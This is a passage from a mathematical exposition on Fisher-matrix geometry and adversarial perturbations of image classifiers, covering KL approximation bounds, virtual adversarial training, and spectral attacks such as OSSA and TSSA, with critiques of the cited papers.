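Here κ₂ is the variance of u, which gives the quadratic approximation, and κ₃ is the average cubed deviation of u from its mean. Replacing δ with −δ changes the sign of u, which reverses the sign of κ₃ but leaves κ₂ and κ₄ unchanged. The leading term in the difference between the divergences for δ and −δ therefore comes from κ₃.

For 0.5v in the example, κ₃/6 is 0.0033. Adding it to the estimate gives 0.0540 and subtracting it gives 0.0474. The fourth term then lowers both by 0.0006, to 0.0533 and 0.0468, close to the exact values of 0.0532 and 0.0469.

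With only two labels, κ₃ is positive when the perturbation moves probability towards the less likely label and negative when it moves probability towards the more likely one. For small perturbations, the quadratic estimate is therefore too low in the direction that can flip the label. With three or more labels, κ₃ tends to be large and positive when the perturbation raises the logit of an improbable label much more than the others.

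This happened in the earlier PGD runs on the toy classifier. The top eigenvalue is 0.424, so the quadratic estimate of the KL at a budget of 0.75 is 0.119 in both directions along the eigenvector. PGD's two end points had KLs of 0.166 and 0.100. The perturbation with the higher KL raises C's probability and points about 30 degrees away from the eigenvector. At this budget, the approximation is inaccurate for both the size of the KL and the direction of the perturbation.

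### How large the error can be

The error depends on R, the range of u, which is the largest change in any logit minus the smallest. To see why, apply the change gradually and let g(t) be the KL after a fraction t of it:

g(t) = log E[exp(tu)] − tE[u].

Both g and its first derivative are zero at t = 0. The second derivative g″(t) is the variance of u under the prediction at that stage, and the third derivative g‴(t) is the third cumulant there. No value of u can be further than R from its mean, so a cubed deviation is at most R times the squared one in absolute value. Hence |g‴(t)| ≤ R g″(t), which means that the logarithm of the variance changes at a rate of at most R. After a fraction t of the change, the variance lies between Var(u)e^(−Rt) and Var(u)e^(Rt). Integrating twice from 0 to 1 gives

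Var(u)(e^(−R) + R − 1)/R² ≤ KL(p||q) ≤ Var(u)(e^R − R − 1)/R².

Bach (2009), in *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression*, proved these inequalities for any convex function whose third derivative is at most a constant times its second. He used them to study how the loss of a linear two-label classifier responds to changes in its weights, but the algebra is the same for changes in the input. In the worked example, R is 0.706 and both exact values lie between the bounds of 0.0406 and 0.0651.

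As R approaches zero, both bounds approach ½Var(u), the quadratic estimate. The table shows how quickly they separate.

| R | Smallest possible KL, as a multiple of the estimate | Largest possible KL, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 440 |

The approximation is safe only when R is small, but for the second most likely label to overtake the first, the gap between their logits must close, which requires R to be at least log(p₁/p₂). This minimum is 0.69 for the worked example and 4.6 for a prediction of (0.99, 0.01). At R = 4.6, the bounds allow the KL to be anything from 0.34 to 8.8 times the estimate. Unless the top two labels are nearly tied to begin with, the bounds don't guarantee an accurate estimate at the point where the label flips.

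A neural network adds another source of error, because Jδ only approximates the change in the logits. The exact formula and the bounds still hold if u is the actual change. But J varies between x and x + δ, so a large δ can make the estimate wrong even when R is small.

Zhang and colleagues give a more general bound on the total error, covering both sources. If M is an upper limit on every third derivative of the KL and the input has d coordinates, the error is at most Md³‖δ‖∞³/6, where ‖δ‖∞ is the ℓ∞ norm of δ. The bound has little practical use because M is unknown and is multiplied by about 149,000 for a CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 8/255.

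They also measured the error on 500 CIFAR-10 images, in a setup based on the Carlini-Wagner attack, which finds perturbations by optimisation. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the error ranged from 0.000027 for a vision transformer to 0.0017 for DenseNet121, a convolutional network. The ratio of error to λ was always below 0.001, so they concluded that the error is small enough to ignore.

That conclusion does not follow, because the estimate is at most ½λ‖δ‖² and so depends on the length of δ as well as on λ. For ResNet18, another convolutional network, the error was 0.00088λ. If the perturbations had an ℓ2 length of 1.74, the most this budget allows, the estimate could be as high as 1.51λ, and the error would be negligible in comparison. If their length were 0.05, the estimate would be at most 0.00125λ, and the error would be at least 70% of the estimate.

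### Other divergences use the same matrix

The quadratic approximation is not special to KL. Take any f-divergence Σ q f(p/q) and expand f around 1, the value of p/q when the outputs agree. The constant term is f(1) = 0. The linear term is f′(1) Σ (p − q), which is zero because both distributions sum to 1. The quadratic term is

½ f″(1) Σ (p − q)²/q.

To first order, δ changes the probability of label i by pᵢ times the deviation of uᵢ from its mean. Squaring these changes, dividing by the probabilities and summing gives Var(u) again, so

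D(p, q) ≈ ½ f″(1) δᵀGδ.

*Explaining f-Divergence-Based Regularization via Local Curvature and Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Jamoussi and Kountouris, 2026) states this result for perturbed inputs. *On f-Divergences* (Sason, 2018) proves a version for one distribution gradually mixed into another. Sason requires f″ to be continuous at 1 and the ratio of the two distributions to be bounded, as it always is for softmax outputs. He also shows that swapping p and q does not change the constant, so forward and reverse KL agree locally.

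The constant f″(1)/2 is ½ for KL (f(t) = t log t), 1 for chi-squared, ⅛ for Jensen-Shannon, and ¼ for squared Hellinger. It is ⅛ for one minus the Hellinger affinity Σ√(pq), because that quantity is half the squared Hellinger distance.

The Fisher-Rao distance d satisfies cos(d/2) = Σ√(pq). For small d, the left side is about 1 − d²/8 and the right side is about 1 − ⅛ δᵀGδ, so d² ≈ δᵀGδ. The Rényi divergence of order α is approximately (α/2) δᵀGδ. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) gives the constant α/2 for parametric models but cites no source for the exact conditions under which it holds. Sason later proved it for the mixtures described above.

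The next table checks these constants on the worked example, where δᵀGδ is 0.1014 at length 0.5.

| Divergence | Multiple of δᵀGδ | Estimate | Exact at 0.5v | Exact at −0.5v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | ½ | 0.0507 | 0.0532 | 0.0469 |
| Reverse KL | ½ | 0.0507 | 0.0549 | 0.0427 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ⅛ | 0.0127 | 0.0134 | 0.0111 |
| One minus Hellinger affinity | ⅛ | 0.0127 | 0.0135 | 0.0112 |
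| Chi-squared | 1 | 0.1014 | 0.1053 | 0.1053 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1 | 0.1014 | 0.1001 | 0.1001 |
| Squared Fisher-Rao distance | 1 | 0.1014 | 0.1081 | 0.0894 |

The exact values differ from the estimates by 1% to 16%. *On the Chi square and higher-order Chi distances for approximating f-divergences* (2013) expands f-divergences as a full power series whose cubic term depends on f‴(1). Two divergences with the same constant can therefore differ once that term matters. Chi-squared and the Rényi divergence of order 2 give the same value for both signs because they depend on the outputs only through Σ p²/q. When the logits are linear, this sum equals E[exp u] × E[exp(−u)], which does not change when u changes sign.

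For small budgets, the constants do not affect the choice of perturbation, because all of these divergences have the same top eigenvector. When the divergence is used as a penalty in training, the constant acts as a weight. Jamoussi and Kountouris study a skewed version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence with a parameter α between 0 and 1, whose constant is α(1 − α)/2. This constant is largest at α = ½, where it equals the usual ⅛. On four datasets, they found the best accuracy near α = ½. For small perturbations, however, changing α has the same effect as changing the weight on the penalty, so the result may be due to a stronger penalty rather than the symmetry of the divergence.

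Total variation is the exception because its f(t) = ½|t − 1| has a kink at 1, so f″(1) does not exist. For small δ, total variation is half the average absolute deviation of u from its mean. It grows in proportion to the length of δ, so halving a small perturbation halves the total variation but divides the KL divergence by four.

Total variation also has a different worst direction. It equals the largest change in the probability of any set of labels. In the worked example, the set whose probability can change fastest is A alone, and A's probability falls fastest along (−0.8, 0.6), about six degrees from v. As with the toy classifier, this direction matches the standard attack with A as the correct label.

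## Computing the worst direction

A standard eigenvalue routine needs the whole matrix G. Zhao and colleagues decomposed G for a CIFAR-10 image in about 1.5 seconds. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so its G would have 22.7 billion entries and fill 91 gigabytes in single precision. The computation required for a full decomposition also grows with the cube of the number of coordinates. Zhao and colleagues list the ImageNet case as intractable.

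Practical methods never form G. They rely on the facts that the product Gd takes little compute for a given vector d and that G has at most K − 1 positive eigenvalues when there are K labels.

### Power iteration

The simplest method that needs only matrix-vector products is power iteration. It starts from a random unit vector d and repeatedly replaces d with Gd, rescaled to length 1. Each multiplication scales the component of d along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the component along the top eigenvector grows relative to the others. If λ₁ and λ₂ are the largest and second-largest eigenvalues, each step multiplies the ratio of the second component to the first by λ₂/λ₁.

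In the three-label example with p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the eigenvalues are 0.406 and 0.044, a ratio of 0.11. The vector (1, 0) lies 42.6 degrees from the line of the top eigenvector. One step turns it into (0.8, −0.6), which is 5.7 degrees away, and a second step brings it within 0.6 degrees. With a ratio of 0.9, twenty steps would only reduce the same starting angle to 6.4 degrees. The error would matter less, though, because even the second eigenvector would give 90% of the largest possible KL estimate.

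### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato and colleagues obtain the product Gd from the gradient of the KL divergence. This gradient is zero at δ = 0 and approximately Gδ nearby, so its value at a tiny perturbation ξd is about ξGd. The factor ξ disappears when the result is rescaled. Since the gradient is Jᵀ(q − p), each product takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however many labels there are. The whole procedure is short:

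```
p ← output at x
d ← random unit vector
repeat m times:
    q ← output at x + ξd
    g ← Jᵀ(q − p), by backpropagation from x + ξd
    d ← g / ‖g‖
return εd
```

In the three-label example, with d = (1, 0) and ξ = 0.01, dividing the gradient by ξ gives (0.2398, −0.1798). The exact product is (0.24, −0.18).

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), the follow-up paper by Miyato and colleagues, sets ξ to 10⁻⁶ throughout, and the CleverHans version uses the same value by default. This is risky in single precision. On a CIFAR-10 image, a typical coordinate of ξd is 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, less than a third of the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers just above 0.5. If pixels run from 0 to 1, adding ξd would leave most pixels above 0.5 unchanged. A larger ξ, such as 10⁻³, avoids the problem.

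Exact products avoid it too. Miyato and colleagues mention them in a footnote but decided against them because they were awkward to implement in some software of the time. Since G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, we can compute Gd exactly by finding Jd with forward differentiation, multiplying it by the small matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, and backpropagating the result.

### Why one step is usually enough

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) normally uses a single power step. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, *Virtual Adversarial Training* reports test errors of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25% for one, two and four steps. According to the paper, λ₁ must therefore have been much larger than λ₂ in these experiments, but other datasets and models may need more steps.

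The inference is not safe, because one step can work well without a large gap between the eigenvalues. A random direction is a poor attack: its expected KL estimate is proportional to the average of all 3,072 eigenvalues, of which at most nine are positive. It therefore averages at most 0.3% of the maximum. The first multiplication by G removes everything outside those nine directions. Suppose that the random start had equal components along all nine eigenvectors. After one step, each component is proportional to its eigenvalue, and the KL estimate as a fraction of the maximum is

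Σλᵢ³ / (λ₁ Σλᵢ²).

This fraction is never below 0.66. It is lowest when the other eight eigenvalues are all 0.44λ₁, which is not a large gap. An unlucky starting point can do worse, but most of the gain generally comes from the first step.

Random perturbation training is VAT without the power step, so comparing the two shows how much that step affects test error. The table gives error rates, in per cent, on unaltered test data. The last row comes from *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), which perturbs word embeddings, and the other rows come from *Virtual Adversarial Training*. All the classifiers were also trained on unlabelled examples.

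| Dataset | Labelled examples | Random perturbation | One power step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 6.81 | 1.36 |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 1.58 | 1.27 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1,000 | 8.41 | 6.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.56 | 14.87 |
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 6.78 | 5.91 |

VAT's results were strong for semi-supervised learning at the time. In the 2015 paper, it cut the error on MNIST with 100 labels from 21.98% for a plain network to 2.33%. The 2017 version, with a larger network, simple image augmentation and an extra penalty on uncertain predictions, reached an error of 10.55% on CIFAR-10, against 11.29% for the best earlier method listed in the paper. According to *Virtual Adversarial Training*, the method needs at most three times as much computation as ordinary training.

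These results concern generalisation, not security. The text paper explicitly does not claim to defend against an attacker, since a perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation size that gave the best accuracy produced images that the 2017 paper describes as "on the verge of total corruption". At that size, the top eigenvector may no longer be close to the true worst direction.

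### The one-step spectral attack

Zhao and colleagues use the same eigenvector to attack a classifier, in what they call the one-step spectral attack (OSSA). They compute the product from the gradients gᵢ of the individual log-probabilities:

Gη = Σ pᵢ(gᵢᵀη)gᵢ.

Each inner product gᵢᵀη is a single number, so the computer has to store only vectors. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Start from a random unit vector η.
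2. Replace η with Gη, rescale it to length 1, and repeat until it settles.
3. Compare the loss on the correct label at x + η with the loss at x. If it has not risen, replace η with −η.

The pseudocode returns a vector of length 1. OSSA's budget ε limits the squared length of the perturbation, so the vector should be scaled to length √ε, as *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information Matrix* (2019) states. It makes sense to test the sign at that length too, since the loss may behave differently at other lengths.

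The sign test is the only step that uses the correct label, and it can determine whether an attack succeeds. In the three-label example, only one of the two signs changes the label. The CleverHans version of VAT has no sign test, so its sign depends on the random start, and it would fail on this example about half the time. An attacker without labels can compute the KL for both signs and keep the sign that gives the larger value, which takes two forward passes.

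For datasets with many labels, Zhao and colleagues reduce the computation by drawing labels from the prediction p, about a fifth as many as there are classes, and averaging over the draws instead of summing over all labels. They also try the Lanczos method, which combines the products from all the steps so far instead of keeping only the latest. In exact arithmetic it needs at most K products. The table gives their average run times in seconds.

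| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full decomposition of G | 1.49 | intractable |
| Lanczos | 0.30 | 58.63 |
| Lanczos with sampled labels | 0.15 | 7.23 |
| Power iteration | 0.28 | 47.79 |
| Power iteration with sampled labels | 0.25 | 3.15 |

They report that sampling did not make the attack less effective, but on confident predictions it can change which attack they are running. If the top label of an ImageNet picture has probability 0.999, there is an 82% chance that 200 draws all return that label. In that case, the estimate of G contains only the top label's gradient, and the next η points along the ordinary cross-entropy gradient, regardless of the previous η. Sampling distorts the eigenvalue more than the direction. If all the remaining probability belongs to one other label, the estimated eigenvalue is 999 times too small.

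### Whether OSSA and VAT use different matrices

Besides sampling, VAT's finite difference could also have saved time on ImageNet, because it gives the same product with one backward pass instead of up to a thousand. Zhao and colleagues do not use it, and they say that their matrix is "not the same as that in" Miyato and colleagues' paper.

The remark is mistaken. Miyato and colleagues define H as the Hessian of KL(p||q) with respect to the perturbation at δ = 0, which equals G by the Taylor expansion of the KL. The finite difference in the three-label example confirms this numerically by reproducing the first column of G.

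Zhao and colleagues justify their remark by saying that they average over the model's own prediction p(y|x), but the KL in VAT averages over the same distribution. They also state that the Fisher matrix is exactly the Hessian of the KL for infinitesimal perturbations. VAT and OSSA therefore look for the same eigenvector and differ only in how they compute the product, when they stop and whether they check the sign.

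### The exact route through a K × K matrix

With few labels, no iteration over image-sized vectors is necessary. Let A be the matrix whose columns are √pᵢ gᵢ, one for each label. Then G = AAᵀ, which has as many rows and columns as the image has coordinates. The product in the other order, B = AᵀA, is only K × K, and its entries are √(pᵢpⱼ) gᵢᵀgⱼ. If w is an eigenvector of B with a positive eigenvalue λ, then

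G(Aw) = A(AᵀAw) = λAw.

So B has the same positive eigenvalues as G, and multiplying B's top eigenvector by A gives the top eigenvector of G, up to length. Zhang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both use this method. For d coordinates, the number of operations needed after computing the gradients grows as dK² + K³ instead of d³. For CIFAR-10, these expressions equal about 308,000 and 29 billion, respectively.

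Ten backward passes and a 10 × 10 eigenvalue problem give the worst direction for a CIFAR-10 image, and convergence is not a concern. This makes the method the natural choice for small label sets. ImageNet requires 1,000 backward passes and about 600 megabytes of gradient storage for each image. For a language model with tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, the finite-difference product requires far less computation.

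Zhang and colleagues also propose trying many random vectors z and keeping the largest value of zᵀGz/zᵀz. They note that in a space as large as an image, a random vector almost never lines up with the top eigenvector, so they apply the method to B instead. With ten labels this helps little, because B is already trivial to decompose exactly.

Wei and colleagues use the exact route to generate training examples. They suggested three explanations for why the resulting classifiers did less well on a dataset with 200 labels. One is that so many classes increase the "estimation variance" of the Fisher matrix. But their algorithm uses the gradients of all 200 labels with their exact probabilities, so there is no sampling error for a given network and image. The other two explanations, underfitting and the use of a single step, are more plausible.

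### How well OSSA worked

To compare directions, Zhao and colleagues searched along each one for the shortest perturbation that changed the prediction. Their main baseline was the fast gradient method (FGM), which follows the cross-entropy gradient under an ℓ2 constraint.

| Dataset and network | Mean shortest length, FGM | Mean shortest length, OSSA | Fooling rate, FGM | Fooling rate, OSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
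| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 2.11 | 1.80 | 94.98% | 95.68% |
| CIFAR-10, shortened VGG | 1.11 | 1.06 | 95.21% | 97.85% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 100% | 100% |

OSSA's perturbations were about 15% shorter on MNIST, 5% shorter on CIFAR-10 and 2% shorter on ImageNet. The paper gives no spread for these means, so the ImageNet difference may be noise.

The baselines were weak by present standards. They were FGM, a one-step attack towards a randomly chosen wrong label, and the iterative versions of both. The comparison left out the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest estimated decision boundary, although both already existed. The experiment is a reasonable test of one direction against another, but it does not show that OSSA is a strong attack.

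Zhao and colleagues also tested whether OSSA's perturbations transfer from one MNIST network to another. They used LeNet, VGG and a version of each trained on FGM examples, and set ε to 2.0.

| Perturbations made on | Tested on | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | VGG | 53.64% |
| VGG | LeNet | 62.02% |
| Ordinary networks | Adversarially trained networks | 22.51% (average) |
| Adversarially trained networks | Ordinary networks | 80.52% (average) |
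| Adversarially trained LeNet | Adversarially trained VGG | 94.15% |
| Adversarially trained VGG | Adversarially trained LeNet | 90.04% |

Adversarial training protected these networks against perturbations made on ordinary networks, but hardly at all against those made on another adversarially trained network. An attacker who trains a substitute in the same way could therefore bypass most of the protection. The transfer results are only for OSSA, so they do not show whether the eigenvector transfers better than the gradient.

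### When the eigenvector differs from the gradient

A short calculation explains why the two directions often perform so similarly. Let A be the correct and predicted label. For every other label j, let wⱼ be the gradient of the logit gap z_A − zⱼ, and let c = Σ pⱼwⱼ, summed over the labels other than A. The cross-entropy gradient is then −c, and the Fisher matrix is

G = Σ pⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ − ccᵀ.

With two labels, both terms are multiples of the same matrix, and G = p_A p_B w_B w_Bᵀ. Its only eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is w_B, which lies along the same line as the cross-entropy gradient. Computing the eigenvector therefore gives no new information and leaves the sign undetermined. Miyato and colleagues' closed form for two-label logistic regression is a special case, in which the smoothness penalty is ½p(1 − p)ε² times the squared length of the weight vector.

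When there are more than two labels but B is the clear runner-up, the terms for the other labels are small unless their gradients are unusually large. The eigenvector and the cross-entropy gradient then both lie close to w_B, the gradient of the gap between the top two logits. High confidence in A does not guarantee this agreement, which depends on how the remaining probability is divided. If A has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01 is spread over several labels, the two directions can still differ.

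They differ when several alternatives have similar probabilities and their gap gradients point in different directions. Opposing components cancel in the average c, but not in the sum of the squared terms wⱼwⱼᵀ. The next table gives the length at which a perturbation in each of the three directions first changes the label. It covers two linear classifiers: the three-label example and the toy classifier from the start, whose prediction at (2, 1) is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090).

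| Direction | Three-label example | Toy classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvector, better sign | 0.491 | 0.996 |
| Cross-entropy gradient | 0.495 | 0.780 |
| Gradient of the gap between A and B | 0.490 | 0.707 |

In the three-label example, the eigenvector and the cross-entropy gradient are about six degrees apart, and the perturbation needed to change the label is 1% shorter along the eigenvector. In the toy classifier, they are about 20 degrees apart, and the perturbation is 28% longer along the eigenvector. Moving along the eigenvector there lowers A's logit and raises C's while leaving B's almost unchanged. This moves the output towards a three-way tie, which changes the distribution a great deal but is an inefficient way to change the label.

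So when the directions differ, the eigenvector is not necessarily better for changing labels. OSSA's advantage on MNIST was observed on one network, and the theory does not guarantee it elsewhere. An attacker who wants to change the label should also try the gradient of each logit gap, since trying these gradients yields the shortest perturbation in both examples.

### Perturbations with an ℓ∞ budget

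The top eigenvector of G solves the quadratic problem only under an ℓ2 budget. An ℓ∞ budget allows every coordinate to change by up to ε, so an eigenvector spread over many pixels can give a larger δᵀGδ than one concentrated in a few, even if its eigenvalue is smaller. Because δᵀGδ is convex, it reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed box, where every coordinate is +ε or −ε. For a CIFAR-10 image, the box has 2³⁰⁷² corners, too many to check.

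A common shortcut is to compute the top eigenvector v and use ε · sign(v). Wei and colleagues do this in training, without testing which of the two signs is better. With two labels, the shortcut is exact and coincides with the fast gradient sign method, up to the overall sign. With three labels it can already fail. Take a classifier with three inputs and the logits

z_A = log 2, z_B = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃, z_C = 4x₁ − x₂ − 3x₃.

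At x = (0, 0, 0), it predicts (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and its Fisher matrix is

G = [[4, 1, −1], [1, 2.25, 1.75], [−1, 1.75, 2.25]].

The top eigenvector is proportional to (4, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 4.5, so the shortcut gives δ = (ε, ε, −ε) and δᵀGδ = 9ε². The corner (ε, ε, ε) gives 12ε², so the shortcut misses a quarter of the possible effect.

An alternative is to adapt power iteration to the box:

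δ ← ε · sign(Gδ).

Because δᵀGδ is convex, no step lowers it. The function lies on or above its tangent plane at the current δ. That plane has slope 2Gδ, so its highest point within the box is the corner ε · sign(Gδ), where the iteration moves next. The iteration can still stop at a local maximum. In the example, four of the eight corners lead to 12ε² and the other four to 9ε². Starting from ε · sign(v) reaches only 9ε², so a few random restarts are a better use of computing time than finding an accurate eigenvector.

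For small perturbations, this iteration is almost identical to PGD on the KL divergence with a step size of 2ε, since a step that large always overshoots the box and the projection returns it to the corner given by the sign of the gradient. Replacing Gδ with the actual gradient Jᵀ(q − p) at x + δ removes the quadratic approximation and takes no more computation than a finite-difference product. When the logits are linear in the input, the KL is convex in δ, so it is still guaranteed that no step lowers the objective. This guarantee does not hold for a neural network, where smaller steps are safer. VAT's loop allows the same change under an ℓ2 budget. Setting ξ = ε makes it evaluate the gradient at distance ε from x, so it follows the gradient of the KL itself instead of its approximation at x.

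## The Riemannian view of the input space

G(x) changes from one input to the next, so an attack that takes several steps has to recompute it. A Riemannian metric assigns a length to every small step, by a rule that may vary from place to place. On a Mercator map, for example, a centimetre near the pole represents a shorter distance on the ground than a centimetre at the equator. Adding up the lengths of small steps gives the length of a path, and a geodesic is a path that is the shortest route between any two nearby points on it. Taking √(δᵀGδ) as the length of a small perturbation δ makes G a metric on inputs, derived from a metric on label distributions.

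### Distances between label distributions

The Fisher metric gives a small change dp in a label distribution the squared length Σ dpᵢ²/pᵢ, so the same change is longer when it affects an improbable label. Moving 0.01 of probability from the first label to the second has length 0.020 starting from (0.5, 0.5), but 0.083 starting from (0.99, 0.01).

Taking square roots of the probabilities turns this metric into the ordinary metric on a sphere, up to a constant factor. Let ψᵢ = √pᵢ. The squares of the ψᵢ sum to 1, so ψ lies on the part of the unit sphere where no coordinate is negative. Since dψᵢ = dpᵢ/(2√pᵢ), the squared length of a small step on the sphere is ¼ Σ dpᵢ²/pᵢ, so Fisher lengths are twice lengths on the sphere. The shortest path between the points for two distributions p and q is an arc of a great circle, and its length is the angle between them, arccos Σ√(pᵢqᵢ). Doubling this angle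 gives the earlier formula for the Fisher-Rao distance. The distance reaches its maximum, π, when no label has positive probability under both distributions.

In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) use these arcs to explain predictions. They follow the arc from a model's prediction to the uniform distribution, look for inputs whose predictions match successive points on it, and score each pixel by the gradients collected along the way. The midpoint of the arc from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.5, 0.5) is (0.816, 0.184), whereas the average of the endpoints is (0.745, 0.255).

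Unlike KL divergences, lengths add up along such an arc. This arc has length 1.37. If we cut it into ten steps of equal length, the KL divergence of each step is below 0.01 and the ten values sum to about 0.09, but the KL divergence from one end of the arc to the other is 0.637.

### Carrying the metric back to the inputs

A network maps every path of inputs to a path of label distributions, and the pullback metric gives the input path the same length as the path of distributions. For a small δ, the squared length is the variance of the change in the logits, δᵀGδ, so the pullback metric is G. At a single input, this only restates the quadratic approximation, in which the KL is half the squared length.

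The length of an input path is at least the Fisher-Rao distance between the outputs at its two ends, because the great-circle arc is the shortest route between them. In the three-label example with p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the step 0.5v has length √0.1014 = 0.3184 when measured with the matrix G at x alone, and 0.3289 when G is recomputed at each point along the step. The Fisher-Rao distance between the outputs is 0.3288, so the straight step is almost a geodesic and recomputing G removes nearly all of the error.

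The same argument covers every perturbation in a budget. If the top eigenvalue of G is at most Λ everywhere within ℓ2 distance ε of x, then no allowed perturbation can move the output by more than ε√Λ in Fisher-Rao distance. Knowing G only at x does not guarantee this. Λ is hard to find because it requires bounding the eigenvalue over a ball in thousands of dimensions.

### The claim that OSSA's perturbation is optimal

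Zhao and colleagues use the pullback metric to argue that OSSA finds an optimal perturbation. They call a perturbation optimal if the network acts as an isometry, a map that preserves lengths, along the geodesic that starts in the direction of the perturbation. Their proof relies on the kernel of G, the set of directions to which G gives zero length. The top eigenvector has a positive eigenvalue, so it is orthogonal to the kernel. The network preserves lengths in such directions, so the top eigenvector is optimal.

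Every direction orthogonal to the kernel is optimal in the theorem's sense, not only the top eigenvector. The pullback metric defines the length of an input step as the length of the resulting output change, so the network preserves that length by construction. In the three-label example, the second eigenvector is as optimal as the first, although its estimated KL at length 0.5 is 0.0055, against 0.0507 for the first. The perturbation −0.5v is also optimal, yet it makes the predicted label more probable. The theorem therefore does not establish whether a perturbation changes the label. The top eigenvector differs from the other directions because it maximises δᵀGδ for a given ℓ2 length.

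The theorem also requires PPᵀ to be invertible, where P is the Jacobian of the probabilities with respect to the input. No softmax classifier meets this condition, because the probabilities always sum to 1, so every column of P sums to zero and PPᵀ sends the vector (1, …, 1) to zero. Leaving out one redundant probability fixes this, but the theorem still places no real restriction on the network. An isometry between the Fisher and Euclidean metrics would restrict it, and Shi Garrier (2024) uses a training term to push a model towards one.

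### What is invariant and what is not

The Fisher metric gives the same lengths whether we describe a distribution by its probabilities, its logits or their square-root coordinates. It is also unaffected by distinctions that carry no information. Suppose a classifier splits the label "dog" into "dog, heads" and "dog, tails" by tossing a coin. The term √(pq) for "dog" becomes two terms of √(p/2 · q/2), whose sum is still √(pq), so Fisher-Rao distances don't change. The Euclidean distance between the two lists of probabilities would shrink. Martino and Tschiatschek note that the Fisher metric is the only metric with this kind of invariance, up to a constant factor.

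Zhao and colleagues value the invariance because it removes the influence of irrelevant variables such as the structure of the network. Two networks that compute the same probabilities do have the same G, but PGD on the KL divergence would also work identically on both, as would any other attack that depends only on how the probabilities vary with the input.

The worst direction is not invariant, because it also depends on the budget. In the three-label example, suppose we measure x₂ in units ten times as large. The matrix becomes

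G = [[0.24, −1.8], [−1.8, 21]],

and every path keeps its length. But the top eigenvector, converted back to the old units, now points along (−0.009, 1.000) instead of (−0.736, 0.677). The attack that used to lower A's logit and raise B's now does almost nothing but raise B's. The classifier is the same, and only the meaning of "a perturbation of length ε" has changed. Rescaling the colour channels of an image separately has the same effect. The geometry of the outputs cannot settle which input changes should count as small, so somebody still has to choose the Euclidean budget by hand.

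### Inputs with the same output

G has so few positive eigenvalues that it gives zero length to most directions in the input space. It is only positive semi-definite, so the metric is degenerate and two different inputs can be at distance zero. G also has no inverse, so Martino and Tschiatschek add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it before solving equations that involve it.

The zero-length directions join up into surfaces along which an input can move any distance without changing the output. *Adversarial attacks on neural networks through canonical Riemannian foliations* (Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel, 2022) describes these surfaces with foliation theory. A foliation divides a space into leaves that lie alongside one another, like the pages of a book. *The Geometry of Neural Networks* (Tron, 2025) gives the example of a function that maps each point on a globe to its latitude,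 where the leaves are the circles of latitude. In a classifier, each leaf is a connected set of inputs with the same output.

An attacker wants to move across the leaves, in the directions orthogonal to the kernel. On the globe, these transverse directions follow the meridians. With two labels, there is at most one transverse direction at each input, and following it traces a curve. With more labels, the transverse directions need not fit together into surfaces. For them to do so, Frobenius's theorem requires that the number of independent directions be the same everywhere and that small back-and-forth moves along any two of them produce no net move outside their span.

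The first condition often fails in practice, as it does at the poles of a globe, where the circle of latitude shrinks to a point. On MNIST, Tron found that the rank of G varied from one image to another and was lower near images that resembled the training data. Part of this drop is probably numerical. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so high confidence alone cannot reduce the rank, but it can make eigenvalues too small for a computer to distinguish from zero.

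For ReLU networks, Tron cites a theorem, proved with Rita Fioresi, that the transverse directions are well behaved except on a set of zero volume. Most inputs cause no trouble because the Jacobian J is constant within each linear piece of the network. The transverse directions are therefore the same at every input in a piece, and the surfaces they form are flat there and bend only where two pieces meet.

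### The two-step spectral attack

Tron and colleagues pose the attack as a problem about geodesics. The attacker starts at x, chooses an initial direction and length v, and follows the corresponding geodesic to its end point, written exp_x(v). The aim is to

maximise vᵀG(x)v subject to ‖exp_x(v) − x‖₂ ≤ ε.

The attacker looks for the input furthest from x under the pullback metric but still within the Euclidean budget. OSSA approximates the solution by treating the geodesic as a straight line.

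The distance in this problem is the length of the shortest path between two inputs under the pullback metric, so inputs with identical outputs can be far apart. Consider a classifier trained on XOR, where the correct label is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have label 0. Suppose the network gives label 1 a probability of 0.01 at both corners, and every path between them passes through a point where that probability is 0.5. Moving from one corner to the other is a failed attack because the output is the same, but the corners are at least 2.74 apart, since every path must go up to 0.5 and come down again. An input where label 1 has reached 0.6, which is a successful attack, can be as close as 1.57 to the starting corner. Taken literally, maximizing this distance means choosing the failed attack over the successful one whenever the budget allows both.

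Each candidate geodesic requires the solution of a differential equation, which Tron and colleagues rule out as too slow. Tron, in *CurvNetAttack*, the code for the paper, does include an experimental version that follows a true geodesic, with the warning "very slow". The attack they propose, the two-step spectral attack (TSSA), uses two straight steps instead:

1. Find the top eigenvector of G(x) and scale it to length 0.6ε. Choose the sign that leaves the predicted label less probable. Call the result v.
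2. Recompute G at x + v, find its top eigenvector, and scale it to length 0.4ε. Choose the sign that does not point back against v. Call the result w.
3. Return x + v + w.

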